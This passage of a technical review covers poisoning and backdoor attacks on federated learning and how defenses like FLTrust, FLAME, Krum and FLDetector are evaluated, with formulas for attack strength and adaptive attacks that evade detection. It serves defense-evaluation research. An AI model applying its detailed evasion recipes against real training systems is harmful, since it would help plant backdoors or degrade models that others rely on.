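A low threshold slows honest learning, and a high one lets the attacker reverse the direction of training. The best threshold also changes over time. If the honest updates later shrink to a tenth of their size, $M = 1.2$, which worked best before, gives a mean of −0.03, so the model moves the wrong way. An experimenter who sets $M$ from early rounds and starts the attack near convergence may therefore blame norm clipping for a failure caused by a poorly chosen threshold. FLAME uses the median length in each round as its threshold, which shrinks along with the updates.

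### The size and bias of the root dataset

*BackFed* objects that FLTrust's root dataset contradicts the privacy guarantee of federated learning. This objection is too broad, because an operator could collect 100 examples from paid volunteers without accessing any client's data. It would be harder to ensure that those examples resemble the clients' data.

Suppose half of the clients hold one kind of data and half another, and the two kinds produce gradients of equal length at right angles. If 90% of the root data is of the first kind, FLTrust gives the first group a trust score of 0.99 and the second group 0.11. It then scales all updates to the same length and averages them, weighted by trust score, so the biased root data reduces the second group's influence on the model from 50% to 10% even without an attacker.

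Cao and colleagues tested how biased root data affects FLTrust by drawing a growing share of the root examples from one class. FLTrust withstood a moderate bias but not a strong one. About 100 root examples were enough when they matched the clients' data, but the datasets had at most ten classes. With the 62 classes of FEMNIST, 100 random examples would miss about 12 classes, even if all classes were equally common. A test of FLTrust on a dataset with that many classes should vary both the size and the mix of the root data.

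### Tuning on the test attack

Choosing $M$, the trimming level or any other setting by looking at results against an attack, and then reporting results against that same attack, overstates the defense. Part of the overstatement is chance. If ten thresholds work equally well and ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of ten results will be about 8 points below the true average. The rest is a real improvement against that attack, but the chosen threshold may suit the length of its updates and fail against shorter ones, and a real operator doesn't know which attack is coming.

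The recommended settings in Lachnit and Karame have this weakness to some degree, since the search for them used the same four attacks as the final tests. During the search, the attacker tuned its own settings one at a time. The final tests added an attacker who tuned them all together. Against FoolsGold, A3FL reached an ASR of 52.5% with settings tuned one at a time and 72.8% with settings tuned together. Part of that gap reflects the stronger attacker, but the first result alone would have made the system look much safer. The search also found similar settings when it optimized for each attack separately, which suggests that the recommendation is not closely fitted to any one of them.

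Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing settings on clean runs, or on attacks they leave out of the final test. *BackFed* mostly keeps the settings from each defense's original paper. This prevents tuning the defenses on *BackFed*'s own attacks, but a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another. Results across a range of settings would show how much a defense's performance depends on the particular values chosen.

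### FedRecover against plain retraining

FedRecover has an obvious competitor. Once the server knows which clients are malicious, it can discard the model and train a new one with the honest clients. FedRecover's advantage is supposed to be that it needs fewer exact updates from them. For an original run of $T$ rounds, with $T_w$ exact rounds at the start, $T_f$ at the end and one every $T_c$ rounds in between, it needs at least

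$$T_w + \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} + T_f$$

rounds of exact updates.

Khan and colleagues compared FedRecover with retraining from scratch, giving both the same number of exact updates. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with exact updates in 20% of rounds, while retraining for the equivalent 40 rounds reached about 80%. These numbers imply an original run of 200 rounds, the length they used for FEMNIST. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, FedRecover fully restored the original accuracy, but so did retraining with the same number of exact updates.

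FedRecover had looked more useful than it was because it was tested with FedSGD, which trains slowly. With Khan and colleagues' MNIST settings for FedSGD ($T = 2{,}000$, $T_w = 20$, $T_c = 10$), the formula gives at least 218 rounds of exact updates, and the recovered model reached 91% accuracy. Their FedAvg run without an attack reached 98% in 50 rounds, although each round required more work from the clients. FedRecover also needs to store past updates, which took up about 200 GB for 1,000 rounds on MNIST.

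## Standard attacks and how their strength is set

A badly chosen attack parameter can make almost any defense look good. Most tests of untargeted attacks use the same few attacks. Blades, a software library for simulating poisoning, includes random noise, label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE, inner product manipulation and one of the optimized-distance attacks. Many papers also use the Fang attack.

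In the table, $g$ is the update a malicious client would have sent if it were honest, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, computed separately for each model parameter.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What it must know | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers with variance $v$ | Nothing | $v$ |
| Sign flipping | $-\lambda g$ | Its own data | $\lambda$ |
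| Label flipping | An update trained on wrong labels | Its own data | Share of labels flipped |
| ALIE | $\mu - z\sigma$ | Honest mean and spread, or an estimate | $z$ |
| Inner product manipulation | $-\varepsilon\mu$ | Honest mean | $\varepsilon$ |
| Fang attack | Values pushed against the honest direction | Honest updates and the aggregation rule | A search, or the range of honest values |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum | $\mu + \gamma p$, with $p$ a harmful direction | Honest updates | A search for the largest $\gamma$ |
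| Dyn-Opt | $\mu + \gamma p$ | Honest updates and the aggregation rule | A search for the largest $\gamma$ |

### Noise, flipped signs and flipped labels

"Gaussian noise" can mean at least three different attacks. Zhang and colleagues replace the update with random numbers centered on zero. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) adds noise with a mean and a variance of 0.1 to the honest update. In a model with a million parameters, that noise has a length of about 330, and its nonzero mean shifts every parameter in the same direction. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* fits a normal distribution to the clients' values for each parameter and draws from that, so the malicious values look like honest ones. This version does very little damage, raising a neural network's error from 6% to 7% with the trimmed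 mean on MNIST.

If 20% of clients use sign flipping against the plain mean and all honest updates are alike, $\lambda = 1$ shrinks the average to 60% of its honest size, $\lambda = 4$ cancels it, and anything larger reverses it. At $\lambda = 1$ the attack therefore mainly slows training, while a large $\lambda$ produces long updates that norm clipping shortens.

Label flipping usually changes class $l$ to $L - 1 - l$, where $L$ is the number of classes, so on MNIST zeros become nines and ones become eights. Zhang and colleagues also list versions that assign random labels or a single target label, and they use the single-target version in their own tests. The attacker trains normally on the wrong labels and has no scaling factor to increase. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) suggest in *Fall of Empires* that the median survived label flipping in earlier tests because the poisoned gradients probably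 fell on both sides of the honest ones, whereas an effective attack puts them all on one side.

### ALIE and the number 0.34

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed ALIE, in which the attacker makes a small change to every parameter instead of a large change to a few. The attacker chooses a value far enough from the honest mean to do harm, but close enough that some honest clients lie even further out. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, the common formula is

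$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-f-s}{n-f}\right), \qquad s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - f$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A majority of 50 is 26, so the attacker needs $s = 14$ honest clients on its side.
2. It wants those 14 to lie beyond its own value and the other 24 of the 38 honest clients to lie on the near side.
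3. The share is 24/38, or 63.2%, which gives $z \approx 0.34$.

Each malicious client then sends $\mu - 0.34\sigma$. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 50 values for one parameter are 14 honest, then 12 malicious, then 24 honest. The median is the average of the 25th and 26th values, which are both malicious, so the attacker moves the median down by 0.34 standard deviations.

The first version of the ALIE paper uses a different ratio, $(n-s)/n$. Zhang and colleagues use the ratio above, as does one of the paper's published reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019). Two programs that each follow "the ALIE formula" can therefore run attacks of different strength:

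| Malicious clients | $z$ with the first version's ratio | $z$ with the later ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 12 of 50 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 24 of 50 | 1.75 | 1.43 |

Neither ratio depends on the dataset, the model or how far training has progressed. In the FLPoison benchmark, ALIE cut accuracy, averaged over the defenses and training settings, from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues blame the small $z$ that the formula produced and conclude that $z$ needs manual tuning. Their setup appears to have had 24 malicious clients of 50 on MNIST and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10. If so, the attack was about nine times as strong on MNIST, measured in standard deviations, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of the dataset.

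At equal attack strength, CIFAR-10 is an easier target than MNIST. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defense, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. They attribute the difference to clients disagreeing more on a harder task, which makes a standard deviation a larger step.

Baruch and colleagues also departed from the formula in their main experiments, which had 51 clients. They set $z = 1.5$ on MNIST and $z = 1$ on CIFAR-10, where the later ratio gives about 0.36 and 0.28. At $z = 1$, with 20% malicious clients, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 66% of its original value under Krum, by 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean and by 28% under the plain mean. Using the paper's formula would produce a much weaker attack than the one that gave these results.

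Some later papers fix the value. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses $z = 1$. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a defense, reports that the formula was ineffective in a cross-silo federation and sets $z$ slightly above 1, based on how much the attack damages an undefended model. This is better than using the default, but the value of $z$ that works best against the plain mean can be a poor choice against a robust rule.

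### Inner product manipulation

Xie and colleagues noticed a gap in the guarantees for robust aggregation. The proofs limit how far the server's result can be from the honest mean, but training makes progress only if the result points in roughly the same direction as the honest gradient (a positive inner product). Late in training the honest gradient is small, so an error well within the proven limit can make the result point the opposite way.

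The attacker exploits this by sending $-\varepsilon\mu$ from every malicious client. Two small examples adapted from *Fall of Empires* show how the best $\varepsilon$ depends on the defense:

| Rule and honest values | Small malicious values | Large malicious values |
|---|---|---|
| Median; −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | Two clients send −0.01; result −0.01 | Two clients send −1; result −0.1 |
| Krum; 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38, 0.5 | Three clients send −0.1; result −0.1 | Three clients send −2.17; result 0.14 |

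Larger values do more damage to the median until they pass the lowest honest value. Krum chooses the update with the closest neighbors, so it can select one of three identical malicious values if they are near the honest ones, but not if they are far away.

The same contrast appeared when Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. The median, with 12 malicious clients, failed at every positive $\varepsilon$ they tried. Krum, with 11, failed at small values and even at $\varepsilon = 1$, but withstood the attack at $\varepsilon = 10$. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a similar attacker who sent a very long vector in the opposite direction, which put their test in the range of strengths where Krum works.

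Even the meaning of $\varepsilon$ can change between papers. Zhang and colleagues print the formula with the sum of the honest updates instead of their mean, $\mu$. Taken literally, this means that with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 38 honest clients, malicious clients would send $-3.8\mu$ instead of $-0.1\mu$.

### Attacks that search for their own strength

The Fang attack comes in different versions for different rules. Against Krum, the attacker submits the model

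$$w' = w - \lambda s$$

where $w$ is the current global model and $s$ now holds a +1 or −1 for each parameter, depending on whether honest training would raise or lower it. The attacker starts from an upper limit for $\lambda$, simulates Krum, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the malicious model or $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001. The other malicious clients submit nearly identical models to give it close neighbors.

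The attacker needs no such search against the trimmed mean or the median. If honest training would raise a parameter, the attacker sends values just below the lowest honest value, and if it would lower the parameter, the attacker sends values just above the highest. More extreme values have no greater effect, just as −100 and 0.8 gave the same trimmed mean in the earlier ten-client example. Papers that report "the Fang attack" should specify which version they ran, because FLPoison describes the Krum version while many defense papers use the trimmed-mean version.

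The optimized-distance attacks start from the honest mean and move in a harmful direction $p$. Zhang and colleagues list three choices for $p$: the reverse of the honest mean, the reverse of its signs, and the negative standard deviation of the honest updates. The attacker then looks for the largest step $\gamma$ that still meets a condition. For Min-Max, the malicious update $\mu + \gamma p$ may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

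$$\max_i \lVert \mu + \gamma p - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum uses sums of squared distances, so the malicious update's total distance to the honest ones may not exceed the largest total for any honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert \mu + \gamma p - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_j \sum_i \lVert g_j - g_i \rVert^2$$

In the ten-client example, both searches end at 0.8, the lowest honest value. With many parameters, the attacker can move the malicious update further from the honest mean. If the honest updates vary independently across very many parameters and $p = -\sigma$, both conditions allow a $\gamma$ of about 1. This is equivalent to ALIE with $z \approx 1$, about three times the 0.34 from the formula. Real updates don't vary independently, but the attack doesn't depend on this approximation because the attacker recalculates the limit on $\gamma$ every round.

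Min-Max and Min-Sum don't require knowledge of the defense. In Dyn-Opt, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and searches for the largest $\gamma$ that gets past it.

Khan and colleagues also ran Dyn-Opt in their Fashion-MNIST test of the trimmed mean with a Dirichlet partition at α = 0.1. It lowered accuracy to 51%, compared with 59% under the Fang attack, so testing only the Fang attack would have understated the loss. They attribute the difference to Dyn-Opt's search for a new perturbation in every round, and found the gap most noticeable when client data was very unequal.

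The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the two attacks also push in different directions. Khan and colleagues describe their Fang attack as a scaled vector of signs, which resembles the Krum version of the attack. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* argues that its trimmed-mean version causes the largest possible shift against the honest direction in a single round. The trimmed-mean version might therefore have come closer to Dyn-Opt.

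### Searching for each defense and dataset

An attack strength taken from another paper suits that paper's defense, dataset and number of clients. A fixed strength may not even suit a whole training run. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) points out that ALIE and inner product manipulation use one preset factor throughout training, although honest updates change in length and spread as the model improves.

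A better test runs each attack at several strengths against each defense on each dataset. For inner product manipulation, the values Xie and colleagues used against Krum (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10) are a reasonable start. For ALIE, the range could run from the formula's value to about 2. The experimenter should report the whole curve of accuracy against strength as well as its lowest point. If the lowest point is at the end of the range, the range is too narrow.

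Picking the most damaging of several noisy runs overstates an attack's effect, just as picking the best threshold overstates a defense's. Rerunning the attack at the chosen strength with new random seeds removes that bias.

Testing five attack strengths takes five training runs, and attacks that search within each round are already slow. Zhang and colleagues found that the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training on MNIST, because the attacker repeatedly simulates Krum. ALIE and inner product manipulation add little time per round, so testing them at several strengths is practical.

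### What the attacker can see

The attacks in the table differ in what they assume the attacker knows, from nothing to full knowledge of every honest update and the aggregation rule. The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can see the honest updates. In a deployed system each client sends its update to the server, and an attacker who controls a few phones has no obvious way to read the others' updates before the round ends. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* says that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice and uses it to estimate the greatest possible threat. Khan and colleagues assume full knowledge unless they say otherwise.

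An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and honest updates of the clients it controls, and treats them as a sample of the rest. To attack the trimmed mean, it estimates each parameter's mean and standard deviation from that sample. It then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean, which should lie beyond nearly all honest values.

The paper on the Fang attack measured both cases with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the model's error:

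| Task | Rule | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Trimmed mean | 40 | 11 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | Median | 16 | 6 |
| MNIST, neural network | Trimmed mean | 17 | 8 |
| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 66 | 64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | Trimmed mean | 18 | 16 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | Trimmed mean | 52 | 52 |

The attack's effect fell by almost three quarters in the first row and not at all in the last, so no fixed scaling factor can convert a full-knowledge result into a realistic one.

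The loss is probably larger when the attacker controls fewer clients. An average over 12 clients typically misses the true mean by 0.29 standard deviations, nearly as much as ALIE's intended shift of 0.34. With four clients the error is 0.5, about three times the shift the formula gives for 4 malicious clients out of 20. The attack can still work because the errors vary across parameters while the shift always has the same sign, but the malicious updates become noisier. Differences between clients' data make the estimates worse, because the attacker's clients may not resemble the others.

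Baruch and colleagues presented ALIE as an attack that needs only the malicious clients' data. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the evaluation did not specify whether the 12 malicious clients followed this restriction. Later papers often drop the restriction. *FedSECA*, for example, computes the mean and standard deviation from the honest clients' gradients.

A defense that withstands a full-knowledge attacker has passed a harder test than it would face in practice. If a defense fails this test, repeating it with a partial-knowledge attacker shows whether the failure depends on information a real attacker is unlikely to have.

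### Backdoor strength and clean accuracy

An untargeted attacker wants as much damage as the defense will let through. A backdoor attacker also has to keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs, which limits how far it can raise these settings:

- **Share of poisoned examples.** Zhang and colleagues poison 20 of every 64 training images.
- **Trigger size.** Baruch and colleagues brighten a square of 5 by 5 pixels, about 3% of an MNIST image.
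- **Scaling factor.** The factor needed for model replacement depends on the number of participants and the server's learning rate. Zhang and colleagues note that clients usually know neither number and have to estimate the factor.
- **Trigger design.** The trigger can be a fixed patch, or the attacker can optimize it during training, as in A3FL. An optimized trigger has settings of its own, such as how often the attacker updates it.

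Some attacks also limit how far the malicious model may move from an honest one. In the backdoor version of ALIE, the attacker minimizes

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{distance}}$$

and then cuts off any change larger than $z$ standard deviations. Here $\alpha$ is a weight, unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. Raising $\alpha$ or $z$ strengthens the backdoor.

Baruch and colleagues first set $z$ and $\alpha$ to 0.2, with 12 of 51 clients malicious. On MNIST with the plain mean, the attack success rate (ASR) was 36.9% and clean accuracy was 96.0%. With $z = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the ASR rose to 100% and clean accuracy fell to 95.6%. Against the robust rules, the attack had already reached an ASR of about 100% at the lower setting. The higher setting reduced their clean accuracy, though the paper gives no figures for this. The setting that beat the plain mean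 was therefore stronger than the attack needed against the robust rules, and it made the attack easier to notice.

On CIFAR-10, even the lower setting had a visible cost:

| Rule | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 59.6% | – |
| Plain mean | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean (variant) | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan (combines Krum and trimming) | 51.9% | 84.3% |

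The defenses themselves may cause some of this loss, since the paper doesn't report their accuracy without an attack. An operator would notice a drop of four to eight points only if they knew what accuracy to expect, and Baruch and colleagues argue that an operator training a model for a new task wouldn't know this.

Scaling the malicious update seems to lower clean accuracy. In FLPoison's tests on MNIST, model replacement, which scales the update, averaged 69.9% clean accuracy and a 58.4% attack success rate. BadNets, a backdoor attack that uses a fixed patch and no scaling, averaged 94.2% and 73.3%. The two attacks differ in more than scaling, so this is weaker evidence than a test that varies only the scaling factor.

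Badly matched settings can make a backdoor fail as well as expose it. In the same benchmark, alternating minimization, an attack that switches between training the backdoor and hiding it, averaged an ASR of only 5.1% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell to 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such poor results to the attacks having many parameters that need adjusting for each dataset. A defense tested only against that run would get credit for stopping a backdoor that the attack had barely planted.

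An experimenter can avoid both problems by fixing an acceptable loss of clean accuracy in advance, such as one percentage point relative to the same defense without an attacker. The experimenter then raises the attack's settings until the loss reaches that limit and reports the ASR at that point.

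## Adaptive attacks

A standard attack sends the same kind of update however its strength is tuned, and a defense may block only that kind. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defense to look for the most harmful update it will let through. Attackers can read published papers, so anyone who deploys a published defense should expect adaptive attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) studies defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. It defines an adaptive attack as one that researchers build after fully specifying the defense, limited only by what they assume the attacker can do. If they later change the defense, they need a new attack. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to test data, which researchers should use only after the model is finished.

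### The method in five steps

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the papers proposing them had already reported adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had beaten an earlier defense. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own.

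Applied to federated learning, their approach comes down to five steps:

1. State the defense's acceptance test, the exact condition under which an update influences the model.
2. Turn that test into a constraint on the malicious updates.
3. Search for the updates that do the most harm within the constraint.
4. Run the same attack with the defense off. If it does no harm there, its failure against the defense means nothing.
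5. Increase the attacker's effort, with more search steps, starting points and search methods, until the results stop changing.

The third step goes wrong when the search optimizes a poor proxy for harm. The attack can then fail even if the search is perfect. Tramèr and colleagues had to deal with this problem in five of the thirteen case studies.

Krum makes a convenient example. Let $k$ be the number of nearest neighbors in its score. Suppose there is one malicious client, and the honest updates vary independently over very many parameters, each at a squared distance $V$ from their mean. Any two honest updates are then about $2V$ apart. A malicious update at distance $\delta$ from the mean, in a direction unrelated to the honest variation, is only $V+\delta^2$ from each honest one. Krum picks it if

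$$k(V+\delta^2) < 2(k-1)V + V + \delta^2$$

which simplifies to $\delta^2 < V$. The attacker can therefore stray as far from the mean as a typical honest client does, in a direction of its own choosing, and Krum will use its update alone.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, find this limit on real updates by simulating Krum. They start with a backdoored update and move it toward the honest mean in up to ten halving steps, looking for the most harmful version that Krum still selects. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client among 20 reached an ASR of 97.3%, compared with 99.6% with no defense, so Krum gave almost no protection.

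### What changes in federated training

An attacker who wants to fool a finished model can try as many inputs as it likes on its own copy. In federated training, the model changes every round, and a defense that detects an attempt may remove the attacker's clients, as FLDetector does. Experiments also take longer, because each attempt requires a whole training run.

The most harmful update for one round may be a poor choice over many rounds. An attacker who pushes the model one unit in a random direction in each of 100 rounds moves it only about 10 units overall, because the pushes mostly cancel, while pushing in the same direction every round moves it 100 units. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes an attack called PoisonedFL that uses this consistency to keep evading recent defenses. The paper also describes malicious clients that leave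 the federation and rejoin with a new strategy.

Malicious clients that work together can even change the test that decides which updates are accepted. For example, Krum favors updates with close neighbors, so the clients can send it identical updates. Multi-Metrics, a 2023 defense, scores each update by its distances and angles to all the others and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. Fenaux and colleagues therefore trained malicious updates to lower their own scores and raise those of honest clients. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) reports a coordinated attack that defeats Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and MUD-HoG. The attacker must control several clients and know the aggregation rule. According to the paper, most current defenses are designed for a single attacker.

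### A full case: FLDetector

FLDetector's acceptance test compares each update with a prediction. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predict client $i$'s update in round $t$ as

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_i^{t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $w_t$ is the global model, and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of how gradients change as the model moves. The server uses one $\hat H^t$ for all clients. A client's suspicion score is its prediction error divided by the total for all clients, averaged over the last ten rounds. The server removes clients only if these scores form more than one cluster.

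In FLDetector's original tests, 28% of clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. On FEMNIST, FLDetector detected every malicious client in all 16 combinations of four attacks and four aggregation rules, and wrongly flagged at most 20% of honest clients. With median aggregation under the Fang attack, it raised accuracy from 14.3% to 63.2%, close to the 64.4% reached without an attack.

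Khan and colleagues got a very different result on FEMNIST. They made three datasets slightly harder by adding noise to the features or labels. FLDetector still made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on FEMNIST it flagged no clients, so it apparently never found a second cluster. The results were the same under FedSGD and FedAvg.

Khan and colleagues attribute the change to greater differences among FEMNIST's clients, but the original tests also used 300 FEMNIST writers, with the same natural differences. The added noise, the training settings or the software might also explain the change. They skipped the test without noise because its results were already known, so they have no run in which their own setup reproduces the original success.

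#### The adaptive attack

To evade the detector, Khan and colleagues have each malicious client compute the server's prediction for its own update and add a perturbation $P$:

$$g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1}) + P$$

The length of $P$ is the average prediction error over the clients, and its direction comes from the optimized-distance attacks. Malicious clients therefore have the same prediction error as an ordinary client, so they score near the middle of the honest clients.

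Khan and colleagues tested the attack with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% malicious clients. The table gives the range over those four shares.

| Dataset | Training | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FedSGD | 80–100% | 39–48% |
| MNIST | FedAvg | 100% | 1–2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FedSGD | 30–60% | 52–62% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FedAvg | 100% | 0–6% |
| CIFAR10 | FedSGD | 0–35% | 21–37% |
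| CIFAR10 | FedAvg | 67–100% | 13–23% |
| FEMNIST | Both | 100% | 0% |

Detection still worked in two of the 32 settings, both on CIFAR10 with FedSGD, where FLDetector caught all the malicious clients when they made up 5% or 10% of the federation. (The paper's text mentions only one such case.) But it also removed about 20 honest clients along with the 5 malicious ones in the first setting, and about 33 along with the 10 malicious ones in the second.

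On MNIST with FedSGD and 20% malicious clients, the detector raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%, because it removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. The FEMNIST row doesn't measure the effect of the adaptive attack, because the detector had already missed every malicious client on that dataset in the perturbation test.

A larger gap in this experiment is that its table reports only detection results, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether updates that evade the detector still damage the model. Khan and colleagues did test how detection errors affect FedRecover, which relies on a detector. When 30% of malicious clients escaped detection and 30% of honest ones were wrongly removed, accuracy after recovery was 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. But they set those error rates themselves, and the adaptive attack produced quite different ones on FEMNIST.

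There is reason to expect damage, because the prediction starts from the client's own previous update, even if that update was malicious. An attacker who adds the same $P$ every round could therefore drift 100 steps from honest behavior in 100 rounds without its prediction error growing, provided that $\hat H^t$ is accurate. A robust aggregation rule running alongside the detector might still limit the drift, so a complete attack would have to get past both.

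#### The original adaptive test

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. They gave each malicious client two goals, the attack's usual one and a small prediction error:

$$\min_{g_i^t}\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert g_i^t - \hat g_i^{\,t}\rVert$$

As $\lambda$ fell, the detector caught fewer malicious clients, but the ASR stayed low. The paper concludes that updates that evade detection lose their effect. It does not report running the adapted attack with the detector off at each $\lambda$, which would have tested this explanation directly. If the attack also fails without the detector, the penalty has weakened it too much, and a constraint that allows as much error as an ordinary client has might leave it stronger.

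The test also covered only one dataset (CIFAR10), one aggregation rule (the median) and one attack. That attack multiplies a backdoored update by 100, which also inflates the prediction error. The paper did not adapt the Fang attack, which had done far more damage to overall accuracy.

A much simpler attack may get past FLDetector, which is designed to detect clients that depart from the normal training procedure. A client that follows the procedure on mislabeled data sends updates that are consistent from round to round, because the formula above holds for gradients on any dataset. FLDetector's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this attack, since it applies only to attackers who reverse their honest gradient every round, with IID data, the plain mean and a small learning rate.

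Two papers that propose competing methods also report failures of FLDetector. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) finds that it could not accurately identify malicious clients in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives two more reasons: a single $\hat H^t$ can't fit very different clients, and averaging scores over past rounds protects a client that behaves honestly at first and then turns malicious.

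### The adaptive tests for FLTrust, norm clipping and FLAME

Cao and colleagues designed an attack specifically for FLTrust. Because FLTrust rescales every update to the same length, the attacker can choose only directions. It looks for the directions that maximize

$$s^{T}(g - g')$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the global updates without and with the attack, and $s$ holds the signs of $g$. The attacker knows everything, including the update that the server computes from its root dataset. The search starts from the trimmed-mean version of the Fang attack and improves it with random probes, because exact gradients are impractical to compute.

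The attack raised FLTrust's error by at most three percentage points on six datasets. On all six, the error was the same to the nearest point as under the Fang attack, which was the search's starting point. Either the Fang attack could not be improved against FLTrust, or the search was too weak to find an improvement. The search made 100 random probes per malicious client in each round, while the MNIST network has about 140,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues say they chose settings under which the attack converges, but a search that stalls near its starting point can also appear to converge.

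The FLTrust paper also reports results for a variant that includes the server's own update in the average with full weight. On MNIST, the adaptive attack raised this variant's error from 7% to 94%, while the Fang attack raised it only to 10%. The adaptive attack can therefore exploit a severe weakness when there is one, which makes its failure against the real FLTrust stronger evidence that the defense is robust.

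Cao and colleagues did not test FLTrust against an adaptive backdoor attack. Their only backdoor attack multiplies each malicious update by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that factor. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule would instead look for a backdoored update that points in nearly the same direction as the server's update.

Sun and colleagues' test of norm clipping was adaptive because the attacker knew the clipping threshold. But the test averaged at most one malicious client per round and used only handwritten digits, so it shows little about larger shares of malicious clients or harder tasks.

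*FLAME* reports a backdoor success rate of 0% against constrain-and-scale, an attack that penalizes unusual-looking updates during malicious training and then enlarges the resulting update. The rate was 0.5% against projected gradient descent, which keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global one. Both attacks are designed to evade detection, but they predate FLAME and aren't tailored to its combination of clustering, clipping and noise.

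### Testing published defenses again

Fenaux and colleagues tailored attacks to these defenses. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. Against FLAME, it trains the backdoor while keeping the update at a small angle to the accepted cluster and long enough to reach the clipping limit. Against norm clipping, it scales each update to exactly the threshold.

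The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each defense on CIFAR-10. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages.

| Defense | Malicious clients needed | ASR with that number | ASR with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
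| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 76% and 88% throughout, so the attacks did not simply ruin the model. FLAME was harder to break on other data, where it took four malicious clients on a Dirichlet partition of CIFAR-10 (α = 0.5) and eight on MNIST.

These results are strong evidence that the defenses fail against a fully informed attacker, but weaker evidence that they fail against an ordinary one, who can't see the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues say their attacks break 13 defenses, but they ran attacks against only seven. They expect attacks on the other six to work because those defenses resemble, or include, ones they had already broken. Tramèr and colleagues found that each defense needs its own attack, so those six results remain predictions.

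Fenaux and colleagues then propose a defense of their own. The server first applies an existing method such as FLAME and then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images to remove whatever backdoor got through. Three versions survived with eight malicious clients:

| First stage, followed by fine-tuning | ASR, adaptive attack | ASR, standard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.7% | 3.2–3.9% |
| Krum | 26.9% | 3.6–21.7% |
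| Multi-Metrics | 35.5% | 3.1–3.8% |

The paper calls all three versions undefeated because it counts an attack success rate (ASR) below 50% as a success for the defense. An operator might disagree about the third version, where the trigger works on more than a third of images. If only standard attacks had been tested, that version would have looked about as safe as the first.

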